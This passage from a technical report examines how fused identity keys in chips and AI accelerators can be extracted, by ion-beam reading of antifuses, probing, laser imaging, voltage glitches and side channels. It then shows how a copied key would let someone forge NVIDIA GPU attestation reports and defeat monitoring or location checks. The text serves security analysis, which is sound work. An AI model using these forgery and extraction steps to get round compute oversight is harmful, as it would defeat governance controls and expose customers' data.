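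Filling the neighbouring cells with 1s would also make every spot bright, and the conference talk lists this as an option. It is weaker than storing the key's complement there if an attacker learns to distinguish a pair with two 1s from a pair with one. In theory, two broken insulators should drain more charge than one and look brighter, but Zonenberg and colleagues have tried and failed to see this difference. If somebody does succeed, a key beside a row of 1s becomes readable, because each 1 in the key makes a pair with two 1s and each 0 makes a pair with one. A key beside its complement would stay hidden, because every pair contains exactly one 1.

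Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) mentions another arrangement, in which the designer stores a random number in one row and, in its partner row, the XOR of that number with the key. The XOR is the key with its bits flipped wherever the random number has a 1. The chip combines the two rows to recover the key. This helps against attackers who measure power consumption, because the chip never reads the key itself out of the memory.

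It gives less protection against the ion beam. A dark spot means that both stored bits are 0, so the key's bit is also 0, and about a quarter of the pairs are dark. A 256-bit key keeps about 176 bits of uncertainty, the same as when it is stored beside another random key. An attacker who could tell pairs with two 1s from pairs with one would recover the whole key, because the key's bit is 1 exactly when the pair contains a single 1. Raspberry Pi recommends storing the plain complement to hide data from the ion beam, and this arithmetic supports that choice.

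### Attempts to separate the pair

Complementary storage works only if the attacker cannot read the two cells separately. A focused ion beam can also cut wires and deposit metal, so an attacker might use it to connect one of the two word lines to ground. The transistor on that line would then stay off while the other switched on, and the image would show only one of the two cells. Repeating the process with the other line would complete the readout.

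Zonenberg and colleagues tried grounding the word lines once and failed, and in August 2025 they said they had not had time to try again. They also proposed steering the beam to charge only one word line of each pair, which they thought might work with perfect focus. Nobody seems to have published a successful separation since. There is no obvious physical reason why it should be impossible, and both the team and Raspberry Pi advise designers to expect it.

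Even a successful separation would be slower than the basic method, because the attacker would have to alter the chip for each word line instead of imaging a whole region at once. Designers can add to this work by scattering a key over many pages. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest forcing the attacker to deal with nearly all of the memory's word lines, of which there are about 2,048.

Raspberry Pi also suggests storing a large block of random data with its complement and computing the key as a hash of the block. A single wrong bit in the block gives a completely different key, so the attacker has to read it almost perfectly. Suppose the attacker misreads 1% of the bits without knowing which. A 256-bit key stored directly would have about three errors, and a computer could try all 2.8 million or so ways to place them almost instantly. A block of 4,096 bits would have about 41 errors, and the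 number of ways to place them exceeds 2³⁰⁰. But hashing offers no protection against an attacker who reads every bit correctly, because anyone can compute the hash.

### Raspberry Pi's response

The team reported the attack to Raspberry Pi in September 2024, and the company made it public in January 2025. In *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi announced four valid entries, each paid the full $20,000, and credited IOActive with having "(almost) demonstrated" the extraction of antifuse data. "Almost" is fair for the pairs, but it understates the danger to a key stored beside empty cells.

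*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the contestants, describes how the other entries used brief faults to extract the secret from a working chip.

In the summer of 2025 Raspberry Pi released a new revision of the chip, the A4. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 fixes the flaws in the start-up code that the contest had exposed, along with a weakness in how the memory behaves when its power fails. It does not fix the antifuse flaw, because it changes only some of the chip's wiring layers and the flaw is in the memory cells underneath. New wiring could not hide those cells, since an attacker can strip it off. The company said it had no plans for a further revision, so A4 owners who want protection from the ion beam have to get it from the way they store their keys.

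Raspberry Pi's November 2025 guidance recommends complementary storage and a different key for every device. It also quotes the chip's datasheet, which incorrectly states that antifuses store data as a charge, like flash memory. An antifuse stores a bit as a permanent break in the insulator.

IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) also distinguishes between shared and individual keys. It rates the additional risk as substantial for products that share a secret, but not significant where every device has its own. That assessment is reasonable for a device whose key unlocks only its own firmware. It is less reassuring for an AI accelerator, whose identity key is also unique but may be worth far more to the chip's owner than a few thousand dollars of beam time.

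### Other memories and the vendor's reply

Zonenberg and colleagues tested one memory design on one 40 nm process. IOActive considers it highly likely that every product using the same family of Synopsys memories on TSMC's 40 nm process has the same weakness, because the attack targets the memory and not anything specific to the RP2350. That inference is strong because those products share the memory cell that the team read.

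The evidence that the method works on other designs is weaker. IOActive expects it to apply broadly to antifuse memories, because writing an antifuse always creates a conducting path. But the electron beam failed on the RP2350, which shows that a conducting path is not enough and that the beam must also put the rest of the cell into the right state. As of January 2025, IOActive had not tried the method on other vendors' memories or other manufacturing processes, and no test on either seems to have been published since. The 4 nm processes used for current AI chips are therefore untested too. Some designs could be easier to read than the RP2350's, because a memory in which every cell has its own contact would show each bit separately.

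Synopsys says it has shipped more than 10 billion units of its antifuse memory and offers it at more than a dozen chip factories. The total covers many designs and processes, so it does not measure how many chips share the RP2350's weakness.

Raspberry Pi passed the findings on to Synopsys, which does not appear to have responded publicly. The closest thing to a reply is *Synopsys' Secure Storage Solution for OTP IP*, a trade website article about a Synopsys product for storing secrets more securely in such memory. Rajendiran (2026) writes in the article that one-time-programmable memory is very good at preventing modification but "does not inherently prevent extraction". This is a much weaker claim than the company's earlier one that the state of even a few bits was virtually impossible to detect. It is close to the view of Zonenberg and colleagues, who advise designers to assume that an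 attacker can read any memory on a chip and to encrypt what they store there.

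## Other physical routes to a key, and how far they reach modern AI chips

Before a chip can use a fused key, it must copy the key into registers, small memory cells beside the circuits that use it. This happens after power-on, and an attacker can capture the key in the registers or on its way there. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about every kind of key storage. Even if nobody could read the fuses, the key would still end up in ordinary transistors, whose state laboratory instruments can detect.

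Reading the fuses with an ion beam destroys the chip. Capturing a key in use normally requires a running chip, so the attacker has to keep it running and get past its sensors and locks. The attacker usually ends up with a working chip as well as its key. This saves the price of a GPU and avoids the risk that a verifier notices a GPU has stopped responding.

### Probing and editing the wires

Microprobing is the most direct route. The key travels along wires from the fuses to the registers, and an attacker who touches a wire with a fine needle can record the bits as they pass. The wires are much thinner than the needle and lie under other wires, so the attacker first uses a focused ion beam to cut a hole down to the wire and build a metal pad that the needle can reach. A key usually moves over many wires in parallel, but the chip loads the same key every time it starts, so the attacker can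 restart it and record the next wire.

In circuit edit, the attacker uses the same ion beam to rewire the chip, for example to disconnect an alarm or to keep the fuse-lock signal in its unlocked state. The chip's own software could then read out the key, so the attacker would not have to find the wires that carry it.

In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky combined the two methods to attack the SLE 66 CL PE, an Infineon chip used in satellite television cards and PC security modules. According to Tangem's *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?*, the chip had passed an EAL4+ evaluation, the usual grade for smartcards, and the attack took months. Tarnovsky's ion beam instrument reportedly cost about $500,000 second-hand, and developing such an attack ruins a number of chips. The wires in a smartcard chip of that age are many times larger than those in a current accelerator.

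The chip has to run while the needle is in place, and an edited chip can keep working with its new wiring. The risk is that a hole cut in the wrong place can short two wires and destroy the chip.

### Lasers through the back of the die

As chips gained more layers of wiring, engineers investigating failures could no longer see the transistors from the front. They instead looked through the back of the silicon with infrared light, at wavelengths above about 1 µm. Large processors are usually mounted face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler.

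Thermal laser stimulation uses a laser to heat individual transistors. A register cell contains two inverters, each of which holds the other in its state. In each inverter one transistor conducts and the other blocks, so almost no current flows through the cell. When the laser warms the edge of a conducting transistor, the temperature difference generates a small voltage, as in a thermocouple. This voltage slightly opens one of the blocking transistors, which raises the supply current by nanoamperes. Different transistors respond depending on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1, so an attacker can map the bits by scanning the laser across the cells and recording the current.

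Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, read a complete 256-bit key in this way from a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures. Lohrke and colleagues had extracted the same type of key in 2018 with a microscope that costs $500,000 to $1 million. The 2020 team spent about $100,000 on hardware by adapting a machine sold for laser fault injection. One scan of the key memory took about seven minutes, and the chip needed no preparation because its package left the back exposed. Light of this wavelength warms the silicon but cannot flip a stored bit, so the FPGA still worked and held its key.

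However, this key was an unusually easy target. It was stored in battery-backed memory rather than fuses, and nothing else drew current from the battery, so a change of a few nanoamperes stood out. The memory cells measured about 2.8 by 3.1 µm, roughly ten times the minimum size expected for the process, probably because the designers wanted reliability and low leakage. A fused key in a GPU's register is unlikely to have either weakness. An idle data-centre GPU draws tens of watts at around one volt, or tens of amperes. If the register shares that supply, the attacker would have to detect a change of around one part in ten billion.

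Laser logic state imaging avoids this problem by measuring reflected light instead of current. The attacker adds a small ripple to the chip's supply voltage. In a transistor that is on, the electric field follows the ripple and modulates the reflected light. A transistor that is off has little effect on the light, so the image shows which transistors are on. This works on logic gates as well as memory cells, if their state depends on the key.

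Both methods require the key to stay in place for the whole scan. An attacker may be able to hold it there by stopping the chip's clock, and some cryptographic circuits leave the key in their registers after use until the power is turned off. A chip that clears its key registers immediately after use and generates its own clock would be much harder to image.

In 2021 Krachenfels and colleagues removed much of the expert labour. They loaded random keys into a chip under their control, imaged it each time, and trained neural networks to predict each bit of the key from the images. The networks could then extract unknown keys from other chips of the same type with high accuracy, without any information about the chip's layout. They tested this on the key memory of a 20 nm FPGA, the registers of a 60 nm FPGA and the working memory of a 180 nm microcontroller.

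The owner of a GPU would struggle to repeat this, because the manufacturer writes the identity secret and the owner cannot load known keys for training. The owner could image a GPU and then destroy it to read its fuses, but that would use up one working GPU per training key.

### Faults

Fault injection uses the chip's own circuits to read out the key, so the attacker does not have to locate it. A dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser pulse can make the chip skip its signature check or fail to lock the fuses, and the attacker can then run a program that copies the key.

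The successful attacks on Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a 40 nm chip, show how many openings even a defended design can have. Its makers had added detectors for voltage glitches, random delays and a coprocessor that checks whether the software is running as intended. According to Raspberry Pi, contestants and a hired security company still found four ways in:

- Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the antifuse memory while the chip was reading its security settings. The memory repeated the last value it had read before the interruption, and the chip interpreted this value as an instruction to switch on its debugging port, whatever the fuses really held.
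- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the start-up code skip an instruction and jump to unsigned code that he had already loaded.
- Kévin Courdesses fired a laser at the back of the die, which the glitch detectors did not notice. The chip then checked the signature of one piece of software and ran another.
- Hextree, the hired company, used electromagnetic pulses to make the chip skip two instructions, which left a page of the antifuse memory unlocked.

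The chip still works after each of these attacks, though Courdesses had to grind away part of the package to expose the silicon. Raspberry Pi gives no prices, but Courdesses built the laser system himself on a limited budget, and the company has since lowered its estimate of what laser fault injection costs. Time was a bigger burden than money. Muench described a project that took several months and hit many dead ends.

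Fault attacks have also worked on much larger processors. Researchers used a voltage glitch to defeat the boot security of an NVIDIA processor found in Tesla's Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. The glitch re-enabled a hidden boot program that NVIDIA disables with fuses in every product it ships. The researchers then used this program to extract the keys that decrypt later stages of the boot software.

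AMD's server processors are an even closer comparison to AI accelerators. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin ran their own code on the small security processor inside these chips by glitching its supply voltage. They extracted the keys used to sign attestation reports, and could then forge reports without further access to the machine. The attack worked on all three generations that supported AMD's confidential computing at the time, required only cheap electronics and left the processors working.

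A successful fault does not always yield the key, because the attacker's code can access only what the hardware exposes to software. If software can use a key but not read it, an attacker who takes over the software can make that chip sign false statements but cannot copy the key off the chip. This matters most when a verifier also measures the chip's location, because the chip itself has to be there to sign.

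Faults can reveal a key in another way that requires no access to it at all. The attacker lets the chip finish its calculation with an error in it and infers the key from the wrong answer. RSA, an older type of public-key cryptography, gives the clearest example. Its public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who learns the primes can compute the private key. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for p and for q and then combine the results. Suppose that a fault spoils only the calculation for p. Raising the faulty signature s′ to the public exponent e should give back the signed number m, but now it does so only in arithmetic modulo q. The difference s′ᵉ − m is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, and

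gcd(s′ᵉ − m, n) = q.

Any computer can find this greatest common divisor almost instantly, so a single faulty signature is enough.

*Breaking RSA with Overclocking-induced GPU Faults* (Yakar, Wool and Ronen, 2025) shows that overclocking, which NVIDIA supports, occasionally makes a hot NVIDIA GPU miscalculate, and that these errors can expose an RSA key that a program is using on the GPU. This attack does not threaten the GPU's own identity key, which ordinary GPU programs never handle.

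A similar attack works on a built-in security processor. A hobbyist used ordinary power-management commands to lower the supply voltage of an NVIDIA Tegra chip to about 0.72 volts. The main processor seemed stable, but the security processor began to return wrong results from AES, the standard symmetric cipher. Such errors can reveal the key, though the calculation is longer than for RSA. Software alone can sometimes cause these faults, without a probe or a laser.

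### Power and electromagnetic emissions

The power a chip consumes depends slightly on the data it is processing, and the current produces an electromagnetic field that a small coil can pick up. A single measurement is usually too noisy to reveal a key. In differential power analysis, the attacker records thousands of operations on known data and then guesses one byte of the key. Each of the 256 possible values would produce a different pattern of slightly higher and lower consumption, and only the right one fits the measurements. Repeating this for every byte of a 32-byte key takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for guessing the whole key at once.

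In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab recovered private signing keys from an Infineon security chip used in YubiKey login tokens. One step of the signature calculation took a slightly different time depending on a secret number, and the difference showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack needed about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of measurement. Roche had to open the token's case but did not damage the chip.

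A GPU is a harder target in some respects. Shepherd and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on attacks against phone processors and found that high clock speeds, several cores and overlapping instructions make it harder to measure a chip and to time a fault. But the identity key belongs to a small control processor, which is probably much more like the simple chips on which these methods work, so an attacker who wants the key does not need to measure the thousands of fast cores that run AI models. Large packages also let some emissions escape, and researchers have used the electromagnetic field of a running GPU to try to recover the weights of a neural network.

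How often the chip uses the key matters more. In designs such as Caliptra, the chip uses the fused secret only at start-up, so the attacker gets one useful measurement per restart. At one restart a minute, 10,000 measurements would take about a week, which is feasible for an owner with no deadline. The key that signs attestations is easier to measure because the chip uses it whenever a server requests an attestation. However, a copy of this key is less useful because it is tied to one firmware version and works only while verifiers accept that version.

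### From 20 nm to 4 nm

NVIDIA's H100 is made on a 4 nm process, while the laser attacks described above were on chips made at 20 nm or larger. The smaller size matters little for voltage glitches and electromagnetic measurements, because neither has to target a single transistor. A glitch affects a whole region of the chip, and a coil picks up the combined field of many transistors. Glitches worked on the AMD processors and the NVIDIA processor in Tesla's cars, even though these already used three-dimensional transistors, in which current flows through an upright fin of silicon.

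Optical resolution limits laser attacks. With the lens and wavelength that Krachenfels and colleagues used in 2020, a microscope cannot separate points closer than about 1.1 µm, which was sufficient for cells 3 µm wide. TSMC's smallest memory cell in the 5 nm generation, which includes its 4 nm processes, covers about 0.021 µm², so one laser spot would cover around 45 cells. The best lenses, which sit directly on the silicon, can resolve roughly 0.2 µm and would reduce this to one or two. Register cells are several times larger than the smallest memory cells, so the attack may still work on them, but no published result shows it working at this size.

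Ion beams are much finer than light, but experts disagree about how small a feature they can resolve. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that chip features below 7 nm are too small for most common ion beam tools. Jonathan H of TamperSec, a company that protects AI hardware against tampering, replied to similar doubts on LessWrong. He put the limit at about 7 nm for the usual gallium beam and 1 to 2 nm for a helium beam, which costs three to five times as much.

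The two figures for gallium agree, and the dispute is about feature size. A process name such as "4 nm" is a label, and the wires in such a chip are considerably wider. Jonathan H puts the centres of neighbouring wires in the densest layers 24 nm apart and the smallest feature at 9 to 12 nm. The latter figure came from an AI chatbot, and he wrongly placed the H100 on a 3 nm process, but the H100's wires are if anything slightly further apart than he says.

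On these figures, a gallium beam can resolve a single wire but may not be able to cut it safely. If wires and gaps are each 12 nm wide, the best cut is 24 nm wide and centred on the wire. A cut that is off by more than 6 nm leaves part of the wire in place or damages a neighbour. The beam also scatters and disturbs material around the cut, which reduces the margin further. Wires in the upper layers are much wider and further apart, so an attacker would prefer to intercept the signal there, if the designers have routed it that high.

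An accelerator has more than a dozen layers of wiring, which obstruct access to the transistors from the front. Jonathan H would attack from the back because almost no current chip has wires or protective structures there. The attacker would first have to thin the silicon, which was about 750 µm thick in the FPGA that Krachenfels and colleagues read.

This advantage may shrink. Chip makers are starting to move the wires that supply power to the back of the die, which is called backside power delivery. Jonathan H expected this to make attacks from behind harder within two to six years. Metal blocks infrared light, so the change would hinder the laser methods most. An ion beam can cut through metal, but cutting the power wires may stop the chip from running. Backside power delivery would protect fuses less against an attacker who reads them in a dead chip. The 4 nm accelerators already in data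 centres do not have it.

The package also creates practical difficulties. In an accelerator, the processor sits beside stacks of memory on a shared base, and the assembly is large, fragile and expensive. The cooler presses against the back of the die, where a laser or ion beam would have to go. An attacker who removes the cooler cannot run the GPU at full power, but starting the control processor and requesting an attestation should take only a small fraction of that power.

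Large fuse cells would help an attacker. A fuse or antifuse cannot shrink as freely as other circuits because it has to carry the current or withstand the voltage that writes it, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of fuse cell size in an AI accelerator. The large key cells in the 20 nm FPGA belong to battery-backed memory, so they are not evidence about the size of fuse cells.

### What an attack on an accelerator would cost

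The best-known cost estimate for altering an AI chip comes from the same early 2025 LessWrong exchange. In *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*, Cale asked how expensive circuit edit is and whether anyone could do it to all the chips in a data centre. Jonathan H answered that one modification would probably cost less than $1,000. He assumed about a day of preparation for a single chip, then less than an hour on a rented ion beam instrument at $100 to $350 an hour, plus $165 for an operator.

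Jonathan H has a commercial interest in the answer. TamperSec develops enclosures that detect tampering with AI hardware, and in a job advertisement he describes the product as preventing nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. The case for buying an enclosure is stronger if such modifications look easy. His hourly prices are nevertheless in line with what laboratories charge, and his sum is correct for what it covers, since an hour at the highest rate with an operator comes to $515.

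This cost estimate leaves out the chips that the attacker ruins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a price of $30,000 for an H100. If one edit in ten destroys the GPU, the attacker loses an average of $3,000 per attempt, several times the cost of using the instrument. Even if the day of preparation cost nothing, no more than about 1.6% of edits could fail if the total is to stay under $1,000. Nobody has published a failure rate for edits on a 4 nm chip.

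It also leaves out the work of finding the right wire. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes an AI chip with a model's weights built into its circuits and estimates that copying them by physical reverse engineering would cost at least $50,000. The paper prices the equipment at $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, and acknowledges that side-channel attacks might be cheaper. Finding one wire could cost less than mapping a whole model, or considerably more, depending on how well the designers hid it. Either way, the attacker pays for the search only once, because every chip of the same design has the same layout.

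Cale asked whether the $1,000 would hold for a fairly modern chip with some defences, or only for one like the Raspberry Pi's. He posted a chatbot's list of objections, including that the RP2350 researchers had read data without modifying anything. Jonathan H accepted this but stood by his estimate, because the same machine does both jobs. He called circuit edit the most advanced invasive attack he could think of, and said that reading out the secret authentication key would be simpler. He suggested that it would be simpler still to replace a separate security chip on the H100's circuit board that checks the contents of its flash memory. That might let an attacker interfere with the firmware, but it would not reveal a key fused into the GPU.

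Vladimir Nesov, another participant, doubted that anyone could alter the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, each of which would then have to run for weeks in a data centre. He considered this completely infeasible for more than 10,000 chips if the protective circuits were spread all over each one, though he said he was arguing from general principle, not specific knowledge.

The two positions are compatible because they assume different chips. If one edit is enough, 10,000 chips need 10,000 hours of beam time. Ten instruments running continuously would finish in six weeks, at a cost of about $5 million. Preparation would add 10,000 working days, or a year's work for 40 people. If a tenth of the GPUs were ruined, the attacker would lose another $30 million. This is a large industrial project, but the GPUs themselves would have cost $300 million. It would fit easily within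 the budget of the attacker Petrie has in mind, a secret project with $1 billion to spend.

Nesov's conclusion follows if each chip needs thousands of edits. Petrie proposes building up to 10,000 small circuits into every accelerator, each of which disables part of the chip unless the circuit has received a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits. At one hour each, 5,000 edits would occupy an instrument for seven months and cost about $2.6 million per GPU, far more than the GPU is worth. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it a weakness that the circuits are exposed across the whole chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, but an attacker would still have to disable them one at a time.

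No current accelerator contains such circuits, and they would not protect an identity key if one did. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, so there is nothing to copy. Spreading thousands of locks over a chip makes it expensive to change what the chip does, but a fused key is still only a few hundred bits, stored in one or a few places, and an attacker needs to extract it only once.

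In the same exchange, Jonathan H said he was supervising a project to calculate more accurate costs for specific attacks and planned to release the results within two or three months. No such study appears to have come out since. The published figures for attacks on AI chips are therefore estimates that nobody has tested on an accelerator.

### No public extraction from a data-centre GPU

Nobody appears to have publicly reported extracting a fused key from a data-centre GPU, either by capturing the key in use or by reading the fuses. This is weaker evidence of security than it may seem, because few people have had much reason to try in public. An H100 costs about 27,000 times as much as the RP2350, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes NVIDIA as saying that it has no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anyone who extracted a key to smuggle chips or steal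 a model would keep quiet about it.

Academic work on AI hardware often leaves microprobing out of scope. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that corrupt a model's weights, excludes it on the grounds that it defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally. Researchers who attack confidential computing can often find an easier target than the die, such as the memory connections that the TEE.fail attack taps (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

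Processors from Intel and AMD have had far more scrutiny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the two companies' confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. It also notes that NVIDIA's GPUs have no dedicated hardware security module and rely on a "GPU System Processor" with broader duties. A processor that does more jobs runs more code, which gives an attacker more instructions to target with a fault.

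For this reason, fault attacks are probably a more pressing danger to a 4 nm accelerator than probes or lasers. They do not become much harder as transistors shrink, they use cheap equipment, and they do not destroy the GPU. A similar attack has already extracted attestation keys from server processors. Whether a fault attack could extract a GPU's identity key depends mainly on whether any code on the chip can read the key, and NVIDIA has not published enough about its design for outsiders to tell.

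## GPU attestation, and what a copied key can forge

NVIDIA states that its Blackwell GPUs never expose the fused identity key to software, firmware or the host computer. If so, attackers who ran their own code on a GPU could use the key but not copy it. NVIDIA has published little about the steps between this key and a signed report, so most of the public detail comes from a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University. The team intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's software and H100 GPUs and compared it with the company's patents and talks (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*; Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

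### From the fused key to the attestation key

Besides the cores that run AI models, an H100 has several small control processors, which start one after another. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and on some boards a separate security chip checks its firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks and starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources and starts SEC2, a processor for security tasks. Gu and colleagues take this order from a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum.

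During start-up, the GPU makes a second key pair, whose private half is the attestation key. According to the 2026 paper, the GPU derives this pair by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, much as Caliptra does. The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. From then on, it signs its reports with the attestation key.

According to the 2025 paper, the GPU instead measures security fuses set at the factory and derives the attestation key from those measurements. The two papers describe the certificates and reports the same way, and the team extracted and examined both. Nobody outside NVIDIA can observe the derivation, so both accounts of it are inferences.

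It is also unclear which processor handles the identity key. NVIDIA's patents give SEC2 sole access to it and make SEC2 responsible for the reports. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), assigns attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, as Gu and colleagues understand it. The difference matters more for physical attacks, because an attacker would try to glitch or measure the processor that handles the key. Gu and colleagues consider it unimportant because users have to trust both processors anyway, which is true for a user who wants to know whether a report is reliable. SEC2 also runs firmware, so the patents are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that the key is never exposed to firmware, unless SEC2 can only trigger a separate circuit that uses the key.

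### The verifier's checks

The verifier can be NVIDIA's remote service or a program inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host machine's owner out. It first needs the five certificates that link the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA. The table follows Gu and colleagues, but the signers of the middle two certificates are inferred from their order in the chain.

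| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's attestation key | This GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This GPU's identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's provisioner key | NVIDIA's model key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's model key | NVIDIA's root key | NVIDIA's driver |
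| Root | NVIDIA's root key | NVIDIA's root key | The verifier's own copy |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it and uses its own. Otherwise someone who had tampered with the driver could invent a root and build a chain of false certificates under it. The verifier then checks the signatures up to the root and queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

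If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature with the public attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list some measurements that stay the same for the whole session, such as those of the fuses that control debugging and the firmware stored on the board, and others that can change while the GPU runs. The report also shows whether confidential mode is on, off or in a developer setting that uses the same software paths without the protection.

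To check the hashes, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's lists of allowed values for those versions. It also checks NVIDIA's signature on each list. If every hash matches an allowed value, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

### What NVIDIA undertakes to resist

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode should withstand software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to bring back old firmware or old data. They leave denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and do not define the latter. Their examples of basic physical attacks are interposers on the PCIe link between CPU and GPU and on the DDR memory beside the CPU. An interposer is a device inserted between two components to record or alter the signals.

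Gu's team excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe the connections inside it. This is also why the GPU does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package. In 2025 Gu and colleagues called such attacks "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". In 2026 they gave a narrower reason, that the attacker would probably destroy the silicon. That is a serious obstacle for someone who wants data from a running GPU, but an attacker who wants only the identity key may not need the GPU to keep working.

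NVIDIA has built in some protection beyond what it promises. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention countermeasures against fault injection in Hopper but don't describe them. They also list cryptography at Level 2 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. For physical security, Level 2 mainly requires that tampering leave visible evidence, which a remote verifier can't see.

### Forging a report

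Suppose someone has read the identity key out of an H100 and destroyed the GPU in the process. They put the key on an ordinary computer, together with the GPU's certificates, which are not secret. A verifier sends this computer its random number and requests a report.

The forger's software creates a new attestation key pair and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The forger doesn't need the GPU's original attestation key, because the verifier accepts any attestation key that the identity key has certified. The software then fills in the report with the correct measurements, which NVIDIA gives to anyone who runs a verifier. The forger can copy the remaining fields from a genuine report by another H100. The software then adds the random number and signs the report.

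Every check now succeeds. The certificates lead to NVIDIA's real root because NVIDIA certified that identity key. The status server has no revocation on record. The signature is valid, the random number is fresh and the measurements match the published list. A verifier that had stored the GPU's earlier attestation certificate might notice that the attestation key had changed. But according to the 2026 paper, a firmware update also changes that key, and a forger who had the fused secret and knew how the key is derived could compute the original.

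Nobody has shown on a GPU that a copied identity key can forge attestation, since nobody has publicly extracted a GPU's identity key. But it follows from the design, because everything the verifier examines is either public or something the identity key can sign.

A monitoring service such as Fleet Intelligence could therefore receive healthy reports from a GPU that no longer exists, and the forger could answer location checks in its name. The customer's data would be exposed too. When a confidential session starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a temporary key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties compute a shared secret from messages that anyone may read. The exchange is safe only if the driver can use the GPU's certificates to verify that the GPU sent the replies.

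With a copied identity key, an attacker could put an interposer on the PCIe link and impersonate the GPU. The driver would agree on a key with the interposer and send it the customer's programs and data. The interposer could then open a second session with any working H100 and forward the work to it, so that the customer would still get correct results. NVIDIA lists PCIe interposers among the attacks it protects against, but the encryption would stop only an interposer that lacked the identity key.

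An attacker who copies a GPU's key can impersonate only that GPU, and NVIDIA can revoke its identity. The attacker cannot use the key to decrypt recordings of earlier sessions, because both ends destroy the temporary keys when a session ends. The key also cannot be used to sign firmware or create identities for new GPUs.

### Revocation

Once NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate, verifiers that query the status server will reject reports from both the forger and the original GPU. If the original GPU still works, it can still run programs that don't require attestation.

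Key theft is hard to detect from any single attestation report, because a copied key produces the same valid signatures as the original. NVIDIA might notice the same GPU being attested in two places, since its attestation service and status server both receive requests that identify the GPU. But if the attacker destroyed the GPU while reading its key, only one copy of the key would be in use, and NVIDIA would see nothing unusual. The theft might still be discovered if an inspector asked to see the GPU, or if a forger sold the key.

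Revocation also can't take back anything the verifier has already released, such as a key to a model's weights. An attacker with thousands of GPUs can replace a revoked identity by opening another GPU and extracting its key. NVIDIA could revoke a certificate higher in the chain, but that would shut out every honest owner whose GPUs depend on that certificate.

Updating the firmware does not help either. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a fused seed and the firmware version, so a chip updated to fix a flaw gets a new key that the old firmware could not have computed. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting that seed from EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. The researchers used a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run their own code on its built-in security processor, then exploited weak access controls in the fuse controller. Anyone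 who has the seed can compute the attestation key for any firmware version, including the one that fixes the flaw.

The attack on AMD is the closest public case to the theft of a GPU's fused key, because it extracted a root secret from a data-centre chip without a microscope. That chip was a CPU, and NVIDIA's fuse controller may be better protected, but outsiders have no good way to check. When Gu's team read all 16 megabytes of control registers that an H100 exposes to the host computer, confidential mode had blanked out almost everything, but 1,042 entries still returned values. The team asked NVIDIA to explain what these entries do. Even a full answer would cover only what the host can see, and the attack on AMD came from a processor inside the chip.

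### Why the key cannot change its algorithm

An H100's identity key is an elliptic-curve private key, and each GPU's certificate contains the matching public key. If someone found a practical way to compute the private key from the public key, they could forge a GPU's identity without opening the chip.

A GPU cannot rewrite its fuses when an algorithm is broken, whereas a web server can generate a different kind of key and obtain a new certificate. New firmware might still use the fused number to seed another kind of key, since some newer signature schemes can generate their keys from a short random number. But the first code that uses the key may be in read-only memory, which an update cannot change, and the new key would need its own certificate because NVIDIA's covers only the old public key.

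Before certifying a new public key, NVIDIA would have to know that it came from the right GPU. The only proof the GPU can send over a network is a signature made with its old key, which is worthless once others can compute that key. NVIDIA would have to certify the new key while the old algorithm was still secure, or have the GPU physically returned.

### TEE.fail

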